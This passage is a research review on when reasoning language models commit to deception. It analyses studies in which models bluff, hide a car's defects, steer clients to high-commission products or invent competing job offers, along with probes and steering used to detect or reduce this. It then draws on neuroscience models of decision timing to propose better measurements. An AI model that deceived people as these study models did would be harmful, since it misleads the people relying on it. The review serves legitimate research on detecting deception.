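| Maze Guide | A guide who earns more the longer an explorer stays in the maze | Recommending a direction that isn't on a shortest path |
| Investment Advisor | An adviser paid by commission | Recommending the product with the highest commission, lowest expected return and highest risk |
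| Car Sales | The seller of a used car with known defects | Choosing to conceal a defect instead of disclosing it |
| Offer Negotiation | A job candidate who wants higher pay | Claiming to have a higher offer from elsewhere |

No prompt tells the model to deceive, but some come close. The maze guide's stated goal is to keep the explorer in the maze longer, and the car seller has to choose between two actions, one named for disclosing the defect and the other for concealing it.

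Only Bluff and Offer Negotiation require a false statement, so what counts as deception in the other three settings may not be a lie. The prompt usually gives the model the relevant facts, such as its own cards or the car's defects, but a small model may misread them, and its mistake would be counted as deception. This matters most in the maze, where, as Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge, all poor advice counts as deceptive. The guide's prompt lists the shortest directions, though, which should make honest mistakes less common.

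For each situation, the researchers sampled several responses and kept one honest and one deceptive. They collected 2,500 of each for every model and setting, or 100,000 in total. Requiring one of each excludes situations in which a model deceived every time, so the study can't show how often the prompt alone determines whether a model deceives.

### Finding the jump

The models wrote 43 to 70 sentences of reasoning on average, too many to resample after each one, so Merrill and Srivastava tested only 14 or 15 points per response. In a deceptive response, they first used a binary search, which repeatedly halves the text, to find the earliest point where more than half of the continuations deceived. They then tested the midpoint of the interval with the largest rise in the deception rate, and repeated this step eight times. The search can miss the earliest crossing if the rate passes one half,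 falls back and rises again.

A sentence is a deceptive juncture if it raises the deception rate by more than 0.3, and an honest juncture if it lowers the rate by more than 0.3. The researchers justify this threshold by the sampling error. With 50 continuations, one rate has a standard error of at most about 0.07, so the difference between two rates has at most:

standard error of a difference = √(0.07² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.10

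A change of 0.3 is therefore about three standard errors. Because the search looks for the largest jump among many, this test is less strict than it would be for a sentence chosen in advance. If the true rate never changed, at least one of 14 comparisons would exceed the threshold by chance in roughly 1% to 2% of responses, so noise alone explains few of the junctures.

Moderate rises are a bigger problem, because a sentence that truly raises the rate by 0.2 will appear to raise it by more than 0.3 about one time in seven. Such sentences are probably common, since about two thirds of the measured changes above 0.1 were below 0.2. Chance may therefore have made some steps in a gradual rise look large enough to count as junctures.

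Merrill and Srivastava compared results from 50 and 100 continuations in 100 short Bluff responses. When the larger sample contained a jump of at least 0.3, the jump appeared within one sentence of the same place in the smaller sample 94.4% of the time. But they drew the 50 from the same 100, so the two estimates agree more closely than independent ones would. They also give the sampling temperature as 0.7 in the main text and 0.5 in an appendix, and temperature could affect how sharp the jumps are.

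### How often one sentence tips the balance

Between 16.0% and 58.2% of deceptive responses contained a deceptive juncture, depending on the model. The differences between settings were even larger:

| Deceptive responses with a juncture | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | Qwen-14B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | 44.4% | 38.6% | 26.1% | 39.1% |
| Maze Guide | 81.8% | 50.4% | 48.6% | 17.2% |
| Investment Advisor | 64.5% | 31.4% | 26.0% | 2.2% |
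| Car Sales | 42.2% | 78.3% | 27.7% | 14.5% |
| Offer Negotiation | 57.9% | 4.1% | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| All settings | 58.2% | 40.6% | 26.1% | 16.0% |
| Mean position of the first juncture | 66.5% | 58.4% | 65.7% | 57.3% |

The lowest figures, 2.0% and 2.2%, are about what noise alone could produce. Without the maze, the range across models changes only slightly, to 16% to 52%. In the two settings that require a false statement, the range is 14% to 51%.

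When a juncture exists, it usually comes after the midpoint of the reasoning, and the first one comes on average 57% to 67% of the way through. Honest junctures come 53% to 67% of the way through, so this timing is not specific to deception. In tests by Scalena and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b settled on its answers at a similar stage, but a Gemma model did so after only 13% to 23% of its reasoning. Their figures come from forced answers, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest the position depends heavily on the model.

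Despite its title, *The Point of No Return* does not require a juncture to be irreversible. A rise in the deception rate from 0.10 to 0.45 counts as a juncture, even though most continuations would still be honest. Calling deception settled requires a high rate after the sentence as well as a large jump.

### Deception without a juncture

In three of the four models, most deceptive responses had no juncture. The deception rate may have been high from the start, or it may have climbed in steps too small to count as junctures. It may also have stayed well below 1 until the model chose its action, so that the last random draws determined whether it deceived. The share of responses with a juncture doesn't distinguish these cases, but the honest responses provide some evidence.

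Honest and deceptive responses to the same prompt start from the same deception rate. If 90% of responses to a prompt are deceptive, the rate has to rise by only 0.1 over a deceptive response, which is too little for a juncture unless the rate falls first. Over an honest response, it has to fall by 0.9. Honest junctures should therefore be common and deceptive ones rare when deception is likely from the start.

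In Offer Negotiation, gpt-oss-20b had a juncture in 81.6% of honest responses but only 7.1% of deceptive ones, and Llama-8B had one in 71.0% and 4.1%. These models may have been likely to claim a false offer as soon as they had read the prompt, so an honest response required a turning point. Qwen-7B showed the opposite pattern in the maze, with junctures in 1.6% of honest responses and 81.8% of deceptive ones. It probably started out likely to give good directions and switched to bad ones as it reasoned.

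The average position of 57% to 67% therefore describes only some deceptive responses. For gpt-oss-20b, it describes about one in six.

### What changes at a juncture

Juncture sentences often state a decision. In one investment example, the model weighs the client's interests against its commission, then concludes that "the advisor should recommend Option 2". The resampling results suggest that the model had not already made the decision before the juncture sentence. If the rate of deceptive continuations rises by more than 0.3, it must have been below 0.7 beforehand, so more than three in ten continuations from the previous sentence were still honest, apart from sampling error.

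People can often recognise these sentences. Merrill and Srivastava showed online workers passages that ended just before or just after a juncture and asked what the model would do. By majority vote, the workers predicted deception in 26.1% of cases before the juncture and 78.7% after it. They called the outcome unclear in the rest. All the passages came from deceptive responses, so the test doesn't show how often the workers would wrongly expect deception from an honest response.

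In a second test, workers marked the earliest sentence at which the decision became clear. In 34.2% of replies, they said no sentence made it clear. When a majority chose a sentence, it was the juncture in 96.8% of cases. Individual workers agreed less often, between 63% and 88% of the time depending on the model.

Classifiers based only on word counts do much worse in a new setting. When Merrill and Srivastava trained them on four settings and tested them on the fifth, the AUROC was at most 0.544, barely better than guessing. The vocabulary changes too much between settings, with words like "commission" marking junctures in one and "lying" in another.

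The model's internal activity transfers better. Classifiers based on attention had AUROCs of 0.641 to 0.729, and combining attention with hidden states raised the best result to 0.755. The most useful attention measures compared the sentence the model had just written with earlier text:

grounding = attention to current sentence / (attention to current sentence + attention to earlier text)

Both amounts are averages per token, so a score of 0.75 means that a token in the current sentence receives, on average, three times as much attention as one in the earlier text. Sudden changes in this score were more informative than its level.

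These classifiers use the juncture sentence itself, so they detect a juncture only after the model has written it. Attention also identified honest junctures about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.660 to 0.711, so the classifiers may mostly be detecting signs of any decision rather than of deception in particular.

Merrill and Srivastava also used patching to test whether particular attention heads support the deceptive choice. They used Bluff to select 8 to 128 heads, depending on the model, then copied these heads' activity from an honest continuation into the deceptive juncture sentence. This lowered the average probability of the sentence's tokens by 45.5% to 75.4% in Bluff, and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the other settings. Patching randomly chosen heads had a much smaller effect.

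Some of that reduction comes from replacing the heads' activity, regardless of what replaces it. Activity copied from unrelated deceptive sentences also lowered the probability, by between 18.7% and 69.1%. Activity from honest sentences lowered it by a further 8 to 34 percentage points, and this difference is better evidence that the heads carry information about honesty. The test measures only the probability of one exact sentence, so the model could still deceive in other words.

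One experiment tested whether steering reduces deception itself. The researchers took ten points per setting at which Qwen-7B was already likely to deceive but had not yet reached a juncture. For the next 50 tokens, they added a direction from deceptive towards honest activity at the selected heads. The average deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. Longer steering might work better, because the model had time to return to deception after the steering stopped. The result comes from one model and only 50 starting points.

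### Are deceptive answers less stable?

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) found that models drop deceptive answers more easily than honest ones. Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models had to choose between an honest option and a deceptive one in moral dilemmas where honesty had a downside. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and that person would lose a raise by correcting the mistake. This measures whether a model recommends deception, which is different from whether it would deceive anyone itself.

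The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning first made them more likely to choose honesty, and longer reasoning generally strengthened this effect. More time to think seems to have the opposite effect on people, who were more honest under time pressure in the experiments that Yuan and colleagues cite.

Yuan and colleagues then reworded the dilemmas, sampled new responses and added small amounts of noise to the hidden states during reasoning. Each change reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones. The researchers call deception "metastable", meaning it lasts only until something disturbs it.

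A simpler explanation could account for much of this difference. Suppose a model answered every dilemma honestly in 80% of runs. A new run would then reverse a deceptive answer 80% of the time and an honest answer 20% of the time. Deceptive answers would flip four times as often as honest ones just because they were less common.

Yuan and colleagues' analysis of individual reasoning texts is less open to this objection. They made the model answer after each sentence, using equal numbers of responses that had switched to honesty and to deception. In Gemma-3-4B, stretches of honest answers lasted longer than stretches of deceptive ones. Responses that ended in deception took longer to settle, but the model settled on either choice well before it stopped reasoning. Answers that it eventually abandoned were similarly short-lived whether they were honest or deceptive. Sometimes the instruction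 to reason alone made its answer honest, before it had written any reasoning.

The researchers also looked for instability in the hidden states. They took pairs of responses with the same recommendation and gradually blended the hidden state just before one answer into the hidden state just before the other. In Gemma-3-12B, the answer's probability stayed above 0.5 throughout for every honest pair but for only 83.9% of deceptive pairs. In Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 100% and 49.7%. In Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, it stayed above 0.5 for all honest and deceptive pairs, and differences appeared only when the researchers added noise. The evidence that deceptive answers occupy a more fragmented region therefore depends on the model.

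Reasoning that led to deception was also harder to recognise from the text. Gemini 3 Flash read responses from Gemma-3-27B that were cut off just before the decision, and identified 97% of those that ended honestly but only 53% of those that ended deceptively. Half the responses were deceptive, so these rates imply that Gemini was right about 95% of the time when it predicted deception, although Yuan and colleagues call the 53% no better than chance.

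### Do the two findings conflict?

Merrill and Srivastava find sentences that make deception much more likely, while Yuan and colleagues find that deceptive answers are easy to change. These findings can both be true because the tests restart the model's reasoning at different points. Yuan and colleagues' paraphrasing and resampling tests restart it from the prompt, which removes the sentences that led to deception. Merrill and Srivastava keep those sentences and resample only what follows. A model may therefore deceive in few runs but still be very likely to deceive once it has written a particular sentence.

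The finding that reasoning raises honesty doesn't contradict the junctures either. That finding comes from comparing immediate answers with answers given after reasoning, whereas a resampled deception rate already includes the effects of any reasoning still to come. If 40% of continuations from some point end in deception, the rate may be 70% after one next sentence and 10% after another, but it will average 40% across all the sentences the model might write. The rate rises overall in Merrill and Srivastava's deceptive responses because they selected responses that ended in deception.

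The studies' findings could still conflict on what happens after a model turns to deception. In Yuan and colleagues' study, forced answers often return to honesty during reasoning, but the position of the first juncture doesn't show whether the deception rate later falls. Differences between the tasks may also matter, since a model that recommends honesty in a moral dilemma might still bluff in a card game. Forcing answers and resampling continuations at the same points in the same responses would show whether the two measures differ.

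### Answers settled before the reasoning

A model seems to settle on some answers before it writes any reasoning. The evidence comes from exam questions, an everyday puzzle and moves in a maze, but none of it concerns lies.

Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often reasoned at length about multiple-choice questions when it already favoured an answer. In 215 of 522 responses, their probe predicted the eventual answer with at least 90% confidence from start to finish. On a history question, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading didn't change.

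Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative" but say they aren't accusing the models of deception. Training rewards reasoning that leads to the right answer but doesn't require the text to show when the model reached that answer. The answer itself may be true and honestly given.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on five smaller models that had no special training in reasoning. The probes used the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning began. On three tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sports was plausible, they predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of 15 model-task combinations. On logical deduction, where most of the models needed the reasoning more, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

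Cox and colleagues could often reverse an answer by steering along the probe's direction, and the written reasoning then changed to support the new answer. One model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player, although without steering it had reasoned from a true premise. But they steered at every token of the response, so this doesn't show that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began.

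Another experiment by Cox and colleagues suggests that the models had not settled on an answer before they began reasoning. On questions about anachronisms, probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, with AUROCs of at least 0.988. Yet when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

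Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, reports preliminary evidence from an honest error. Jo told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Longer reasoning barely helped. It seemed to help at first only because a low token limit cut off many responses before they reached an answer.

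Jo read the hidden states with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 17% of the time on unrelated prompts. But it also answered "walk" in five of the six runs in which the model went on to recommend driving. The model may have leaned towards walking and changed late, or the oracle may have been responding to the prompt's question about a short trip. Either way, the reading didn't show that the answer was settled. The signal also didn't grow significantly stronger as the answer approached, and the oracle's accuracy depended heavily on how Jo worded the question to it.

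In the maze study by Okcu and colleagues, the model's preferred move usually settled during the reasoning rather than before it. In all but one of the 753 decisions with a clear statement in the text, the move settled before the model announced it. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked, so a model can evidently act against information it has without lying to anyone.

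How easily a settled preference reverses can also depend on how the text is changed. In maths problems, Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers that gpt-oss-20b had written after its commitment point, and the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. Okcu and colleagues changed the same model's reasoning in the maze more directly, by adding a sentence that endorsed its second-choice move. Even when the model had given its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95, the added sentence changed the forced choice in 62.5% of cases.

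## How do neuroscientists time a decision, and how would the method carry over?

A rat's turn to the left shows which side it chose, but the rat may have decided a second earlier. Neuroscientists, like researchers who study commitment in language models, can see the choice but have to infer when it was made. To do this, they mainly use mathematical models of how decisions form and recordings from many neurons at once.

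Most of these models are sequential sampling models, in which a decision-maker adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a bound. The textbook chapter *Decision-Making and Consciousness* defines a decision as a commitment to a proposition, action or plan, and calls the commitment provisional because people can change their minds. Timing studies often define commitment more strictly, as the point after which new evidence no longer affects the choice.

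### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the basic procedure in the 1940s. Suppose an observer has to choose between hypotheses A and B. After each observation, the observer compares how probable it was under A and under B, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total:

L = sum of log [P(observation | A) / P(observation | B)]

The observer stops as soon as L reaches one of two bounds:

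choose A if L ≥ log [(1 − β) / α]

choose B if L ≤ log [β / (1 − α)]

Here α is the tolerated chance of choosing A when B is true, and β is the tolerated chance of choosing B when A is true. If both are 5%, the bounds are +2.94 and −2.94.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time under A and 40% under B. Each head adds 0.405 to L and each tail subtracts 0.405, so the test stops when heads or tails are eight ahead. The error rate is 3.8%, slightly below the tolerated 5%, because a lead of eight overshoots the bound. The test takes 37 tosses on average. An observer who fixed the number of tosses in advance and went with the majority would need about 75 for the same error rate. Wald and a colleague proved in 1948 that no other procedure reaches the same accuracy with fewer observations on average.

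### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model applies the same idea to evidence that arrives continuously:

dx = v dt + σ dW

The running total x starts at 0. The drift rate v is the average evidence per unit of time, σ is the size of the noise, and dW is a random change with mean 0 and variance dt. The decision ends when x reaches +a or −a. If v is positive, +a is the correct choice, and two formulas give the accuracy and the mean decision time:

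accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/σ²))

mean time = (a/v) tanh(va/σ²)

With v = 0.5, a = 2 and σ = 1, accuracy is 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.881 and the mean time is 4 × tanh(1) = 3.05. Changing the bound trades speed against accuracy, while stronger evidence improves both:

| Drift rate v | Bound a | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.881 | 3.05 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.953 | 5.43 |
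| 1.0 | 2 | 0.982 | 1.93 |

In the worked example, the bound is a log-odds of 2, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.881. The threshold for δ in the even-total task was also 2, but δ can reach it without any accumulation.

The model's decision time is shorter than the measured reaction time. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, a review of these models by O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues (2018), explains that researchers add a "nondecision" time for sensing the stimulus and making the movement. Some versions also let the drift rate vary between trials, or let the bounds move closer together over time, so that a slower decision requires less evidence.

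### Evidence in separate pieces

The evidence in dots and sounds is hard to measure, so Kira, Yang and Shadlen (2015) used shapes in *A Neural Implementation of Wald’s Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. Two monkeys saw a new shape every 250 milliseconds and could look at one of two targets whenever they were ready. Each of the eight shapes appeared more often when the reward was at one target than at the other, so each had a known log-likelihood ratio.

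With a single shape, even a perfect observer would be right only 63% of the time. One monkey was right 85% of the time, using 5.7 shapes on average, and the other was right 80% of the time, using 2.4. The total evidence when they chose was similar whether they had used few shapes or many, as a bound predicts. If they had stopped for an unrelated reason, such as impatience, the total would have grown with the number of shapes. The match was approximate, since the total varied widely between trials and changed somewhat with the number of shapes.

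Kira and colleagues also recorded 67 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a brain region involved in choosing where to look. The neurons' firing rates followed the running total and reached a similar level just before the monkey looked at the target those neurons represented. Shapes that appeared in the last 270 milliseconds before one monkey's eye movement, or the last 180 milliseconds before the other's, had almost no effect on the choice.

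In an earlier version of the task, the shapes stayed on the screen, so the monkeys could have assessed them all at the end without keeping a running total. Kira and colleagues therefore made each shape disappear. A language model can always attend to earlier text, so it could also wait until the end to assess the evidence.

### Following a single decision

Averaging over many trials removes the randomness that makes one trial differ from the next. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (2023), Steinemann, Stine and colleagues recorded from up to 203 LIP neurons at once. Two monkeys judged whether a cloud of flickering dots was moving mostly left or right, and responded when ready. At each moment, the researchers combined the neurons' activity into one weighted sum, much as a probe combines the numbers in a hidden state.

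The resulting curves rose and fell on individual trials, although their average rose smoothly. Curves from different trials also spread apart over time. The correlation between two moments in a trial was lower when the moments were further apart, and for the same gap it was higher later in the trial. The spread and the correlations were both close to what diffusion predicts, after a correction for noise from other sources.

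Among trials with equally strong motion, a higher weighted sum also predicted more frequent and faster left choices. The sum 550 milliseconds after the dots appeared accounted for much of the predictive power of earlier sums, as expected if later sums include earlier evidence. Steinemann and colleagues found that neurons that respond to the direction of motion itself predicted the choice only weakly, and no better as time passed. These neurons therefore seem to supply the evidence that other neurons add up.

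### When a rat makes up its mind

The monkeys could respond as soon as they had decided, so they moved soon after committing. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, studied rats that had to wait. Each rat kept its nose in a port while clicks played on its left and right, then turned to the side with more clicks for a reward. A rat could settle on a side well before it was free to move.

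The researchers first fitted a flexible neural network to recordings from the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper region involved in choosing actions. This method didn't assume a bound existed. Early in a trial, the clicks largely determined how the neural activity changed. Later, the activity changed mostly on its own, in a nearly perpendicular direction.

Luo, Kim and colleagues proposed that the rat commits at this change of regime. To time the commitment on single trials, they modified the drift-diffusion model so that each neuron's relation to the running total changes when the total reaches a bound. They identified a commitment time in 34.7% of trials, and it varied widely relative to both the sound and the movement.

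If these times are right, later clicks shouldn't affect the choice. The researchers tested this on 9,397 trials with enough sound before and after the estimated time. Clicks influenced the choice until that time, and then their influence fell abruptly to zero. When the researchers lined up trials by the start of the sound instead, the influence changed smoothly, because the rats had committed at different times.

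Bondy, Charlton and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide coordination of internal signals during decision-making*, applied the method to three rats with electrodes in up to 20 brain regions. They placed commitment at the earliest moment from which the estimated probability of having reached the bound stayed at or above 0.95 until the movement. Like the definition based on δ, this rule requires data from the complete trial.

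Activity in motor cortex yielded an estimated commitment time on 48% of trials, compared with 35% and 33% for the next two best regions. The clicks' influence on the decision stopped abruptly after the times estimated from motor cortex, but not consistently after those from other regions. A sudden change in neural activity therefore establishes commitment only if new evidence stops affecting the decision at that point.

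An earlier version, *Coordinated cross-brain activity during accumulation of sensory evidence and decision commitment* (2024), reported that the change appeared in motor cortex before other regions. But motor cortex also gave the clearest signal, which may explain some of the apparent order, because a clearer signal can pass a fixed probability threshold sooner. Similarly, a better probe can make commitment appear to happen at an earlier token.

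A preference can also be clear in the brain and still be temporary. In *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields*, Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2022) used a task in which the evidence could change direction during a trial. Firing rates in a frontal region reversed when a model fitted only to the rats' behaviour predicted a change of mind.

### Aligning and sorting the trials

Before averaging, researchers line up trials by a shared event. Aligning to the stimulus shows when evidence starts to have an effect. In Steinemann and colleagues' recordings, the averages for different motion strengths separated about 200 milliseconds after the dots appeared, and rose faster for stronger motion. Aligning to the response shows how the process ends. The averages for all motion strengths came together at nearly the same level before eye movements to the target on the side opposite the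 recorded brain area, which suggests that the decision ends when activity reaches a bound.

Aligning recordings to an event helps time a decision only if the event happens close to when the decision is made. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* points out that early LIP studies used long viewing times set by the experimenter, so the monkeys had probably finished many decisions well before they could respond. A language model that fills in a template presents a similar problem, because the template determines when the answer appears.

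Sorting trials by evidence strength is safer than sorting them by outcome. With no evidence (v = 0), σ = 1 and bounds at ±2, half the paths end at the upper bound by chance. The average of only those paths initially rises at 0.5 per unit of time, as fast as the average of all trials would with a true drift rate of 0.5. Averaging probe scores only over responses that end in a lie can produce the same false trend.

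### How steps average into a ramp

A smooth rise in an average doesn't show that anything rose smoothly on a single trial. In this example, a score jumps from 0 to 1 once in each of five responses, at a different token each time:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Response B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Response C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
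| Response D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Response E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0 |

The average is a perfect ramp, although no single response has an intermediate score. Sorting the responses by evidence strength doesn't remove the problem. If stronger evidence made the jumps come at tokens 2, 3 and 4, the average would rise by 0.33 per token instead of 0.2, which would look like a higher drift rate.

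Variance can also mislead, because it grows steadily in a diffusion process without bounds but also grows over the first three tokens here. A histogram of single-trial scores is more useful, because steps produce two groups, one near 0 and one near 1, while diffusion produces a single group that widens.

Aligning the responses at their jumps would turn the false ramp back into a step. But every noisy curve has a largest rise, so aligning on that rise could create a step even where there was no real jump. It is better to locate the jump with one measure and plot another around it.

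Neuroscientists have argued for years about whether activity in LIP neurons steps or ramps. One analysis of single trials found that steps described about three quarters of the choice-selective neurons better than diffusion. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* reports an even split between steps and ramps in single trials of dopamine activity, though its other analyses favoured ramps. It also cites evidence that changing the sampling distribution can reverse the classification on synthetic data with known answers. In *Single-trial latent neural population dynamics in frontal eye field during decisions*, models with many states and smooth transitions between them fitted best, which favours gradual change.

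Both patterns can also exist in the same system. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* describes how individual neurons can step while the population's activity ramps up. In a language model, single features could likewise switch on abruptly while the output of a probe that combines thousands of them rises gradually.

### When models without accumulation fit just as well

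Very different models can explain the same data, partly because steps can look like a ramp when averaged. A 2026 experiment shows how hard it can be to choose between such models. Sixteen people watched two overlaid striped patterns for 1.6 seconds, then reported which had the higher contrast. On most trials the difference in contrast was small and lasted 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds. The participants didn't know that its duration varied.

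Accuracy improved with duration, as it would if people added up evidence. It would also improve if they waited for one unusually strong sample and based their choice on that alone, because more time gives more chances to receive one. Models of the two strategies fitted the participants' accuracy equally well.

The researchers then added EEG recordings of a brain signal that builds up during decisions. In their model without accumulation, a single strong sample triggered a brief burst of fixed size and shape. The bursts came at different times on different trials, so their average built up gradually. This model fitted the accuracy and the EEG signal about as well as the accumulation model did.

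Other details were inconclusive. The strong contrast difference was four times the weak one, but the accumulation model needed a drift rate 8.7 times as high for the strong difference. The other model needed one 4.9 times as high, which seems more plausible. However, the accumulation model better matched EEG signs that people leaned towards one answer before the evidence began and accepted weaker evidence as time passed. Participants also had to wait until the end to respond, so their response times didn't show when they had decided.

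Even models that all assume accumulation can be hard to tell apart. When slower decisions are less accurate, the cause may be a drift rate that varies from trial to trial or bounds that move closer together. O'Connell and colleagues describe recordings that support moving bounds in at least some tasks, which could not be established from behaviour alone.

A well-chosen change to the task can distinguish between models better than a closer fit to old data can. Prat-Ortega, Wimmer and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible categorization in perceptual decision making*, compared drift-diffusion with an attractor model, in which a network settles into one of two states but can still switch. Both explain many of the same results, but only the attractor model predicts that late evidence will start to matter more than early evidence when stimuli are longer or more variable, because such stimuli cause more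 switches. Behavioural experiments confirmed this prediction.

### Training at one time and testing at another

If the brain changes how it represents information, a decoder trained at one moment may fail at another even though the information is still there. To check for this, researchers train a decoder at each time and test it at every time. The results form a grid, with training time along one side and test time along the other. A stable representation produces a square block of high accuracy, while one that keeps changing produces high accuracy only along the diagonal, where the two times are close.

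In the dot task, decoders trained at any time between 300 and 500 milliseconds worked about equally well at a given test time. They were all more accurate at later test times, which suggests that the signal grew along a stable direction.

In *From Thought to Action*, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in 35 skilled typists who typed sentences from memory. They could read a letter from brain activity for about 1.1 seconds around the keystroke, but a decoder trained at the keystroke worked for only about 280 milliseconds. They could read information about the wider context for three seconds, and each decoder for it worked for 780 milliseconds.

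The rats' neural activity changed direction when they committed to a decision, so a decoder trained only on earlier activity could fail at that point. Similarly, a sudden fall in a truth probe's score could mean that the signal has disappeared or that its direction has changed. The grid doesn't distinguish ramps from steps, because a score that jumps along a fixed direction at different times also produces a square block.

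### A recipe for truth-probe trajectories

The methods carry over best if researchers control the evidence, as Kira and colleagues did with their shapes. In the case of the job candidate who may invent a higher offer from another company, researchers could add short statements to the model's reasoning, such as "this employer never checks other offers" or "this employer calls every company an applicant mentions". They would first measure how much each statement changes the chance of a lie, then combine the statements in different orders and amounts.

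| In the animal studies | In a study of probe trajectories |
|---|---|
| Evidence: clicks, dots or shapes | Statements with a measured effect on the final answer |
| Time | Token position, or layer at one fixed position |
| Running total | The probe's score, expressed as log-odds |
| Response: a movement | Answer onset |
| Time for sensing and moving | Fixed wording between commitment and the answer, such as "Verdict:" |
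| Bound | The score beyond which new statements no longer change the answer |

The score should stay in log-odds because converting it to a probability can make a ramp look like a step. Log-odds of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 rise evenly, but the corresponding probabilities are 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, with most of the change in the middle. Researchers also shouldn't sum scores across tokens, because a constant score of 0.3 would add up to 3 after ten tokens and look like accumulation. For the same reason, they should apply the probe to each token separately instead of pooling earlier ones.

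Researchers need to run each question many times, with random sampling instead of greedy decoding. To study lies, they should keep only questions the model answers correctly without pressure, and analyse honest errors separately. They also need runs in which the model had the same incentive to lie but told the truth, to check that the probe isn't just detecting the incentive.

The first plots should show average scores for each level of evidence, aligned once to the start of the response and once to the start of the answer. The responses should not be stretched to a common length. The next plots should show individual trajectories and histograms of the scores at each position. The histograms should leave out responses that have already reached the bound, because their scores would pile up there and look like the result of a step. A grid of training and test positions shows whether the same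 probe direction works throughout the response.

The most informative test is to insert a statement at different points and measure its effect on the answer, as Luo, Kim and colleagues did with clicks. The candidate commitment point should come from a separate measure, such as resampling. These results would favour each account:

| Test | Gradual accumulation | Sudden step | Commitment before the response |
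|---|---|---|---|
| Individual trajectories | Wander towards one answer | Jump once, at varying positions | Differ from the first token and stay level |
| Histograms over time | One group that shifts and widens | Two groups, with responses moving from one to the other | The same groups throughout |
| Stronger evidence during the response | Faster rise | Earlier or more frequent jumps | No effect |
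| A statement inserted late | Changes the answer only if the score has not reached the bound | Changes the answer only before the jump | Doesn't change the answer at any point |

A set of responses may contain all three patterns, so researchers should classify each response before averaging and allow for cases with no identifiable commitment point. In the rat studies, more than half of all trials had no such point. In some of those trials, the rat may have had to respond before reaching a bound, and the evidence it had gathered so far would then have determined its choice.

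## Does a language model accumulate evidence towards a lie?

Nobody knows yet. The direct test would be to fit a sequential sampling model to the scores of a truth or deception probe, and no published study appears to have done this. The nearest evidence comes from studies of models that adopt misinformation, choose between two answers, or reason at length when told to lie.

### Models that take up misinformation

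Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, came closest to the direct test. They inserted misinformation about health, history and conspiracies into the written reasoning of Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B. At each sentence, they asked the model whether the false claim was true and calculated a belief score:

belief score = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

In about 3,000 runs of roughly 50 sentences each, the scores clustered near 0 and near 1. The model either kept rejecting the claim or switched sharply to affirming it, sometimes after resisting at first. Carson and Reisizadeh described these runs with three regimes: factual, uncertain and misinformed. In each regime, the hidden state has its own drift and noise, and the model can jump from one regime to another. This description was 88% accurate for Llama and 85% accurate for Gemma at predicting whether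 the model would end up affirming the claim. Simpler methods were less accurate, but how much less is unclear because the researchers report their accuracy as 62% to 78% in one place and 52% to 68% in another.

Gradual accumulation could also produce the sharp switches, because the belief score is a probability, and a steady rise in log-odds can look like a sudden step on that scale. The uncertain regime covers scores from 0.2 to 0.8, or log-odds from −1.4 to 1.4. If the log-odds rose steadily by 1 per sentence, the model would pass through the whole regime in about three of its 50 sentences.

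The regime model also has no bounds or response times, so it can't show whether the language model stops responding to new evidence once it has switched. A language model that comes to affirm a false claim may have been persuaded of it, in which case it isn't lying.

Carson and Reisizadeh described ordinary reasoning by eight models in a similar way, with four regimes. Their description predicted the next sentence's hidden state with an R² of about 0.68, compared with 0.51 for one without regimes. They call this a drift-diffusion system, but it describes where the hidden state moves, not a choice between two answers. They also left out small changes between sentences, which makes the remaining movement look more abrupt.

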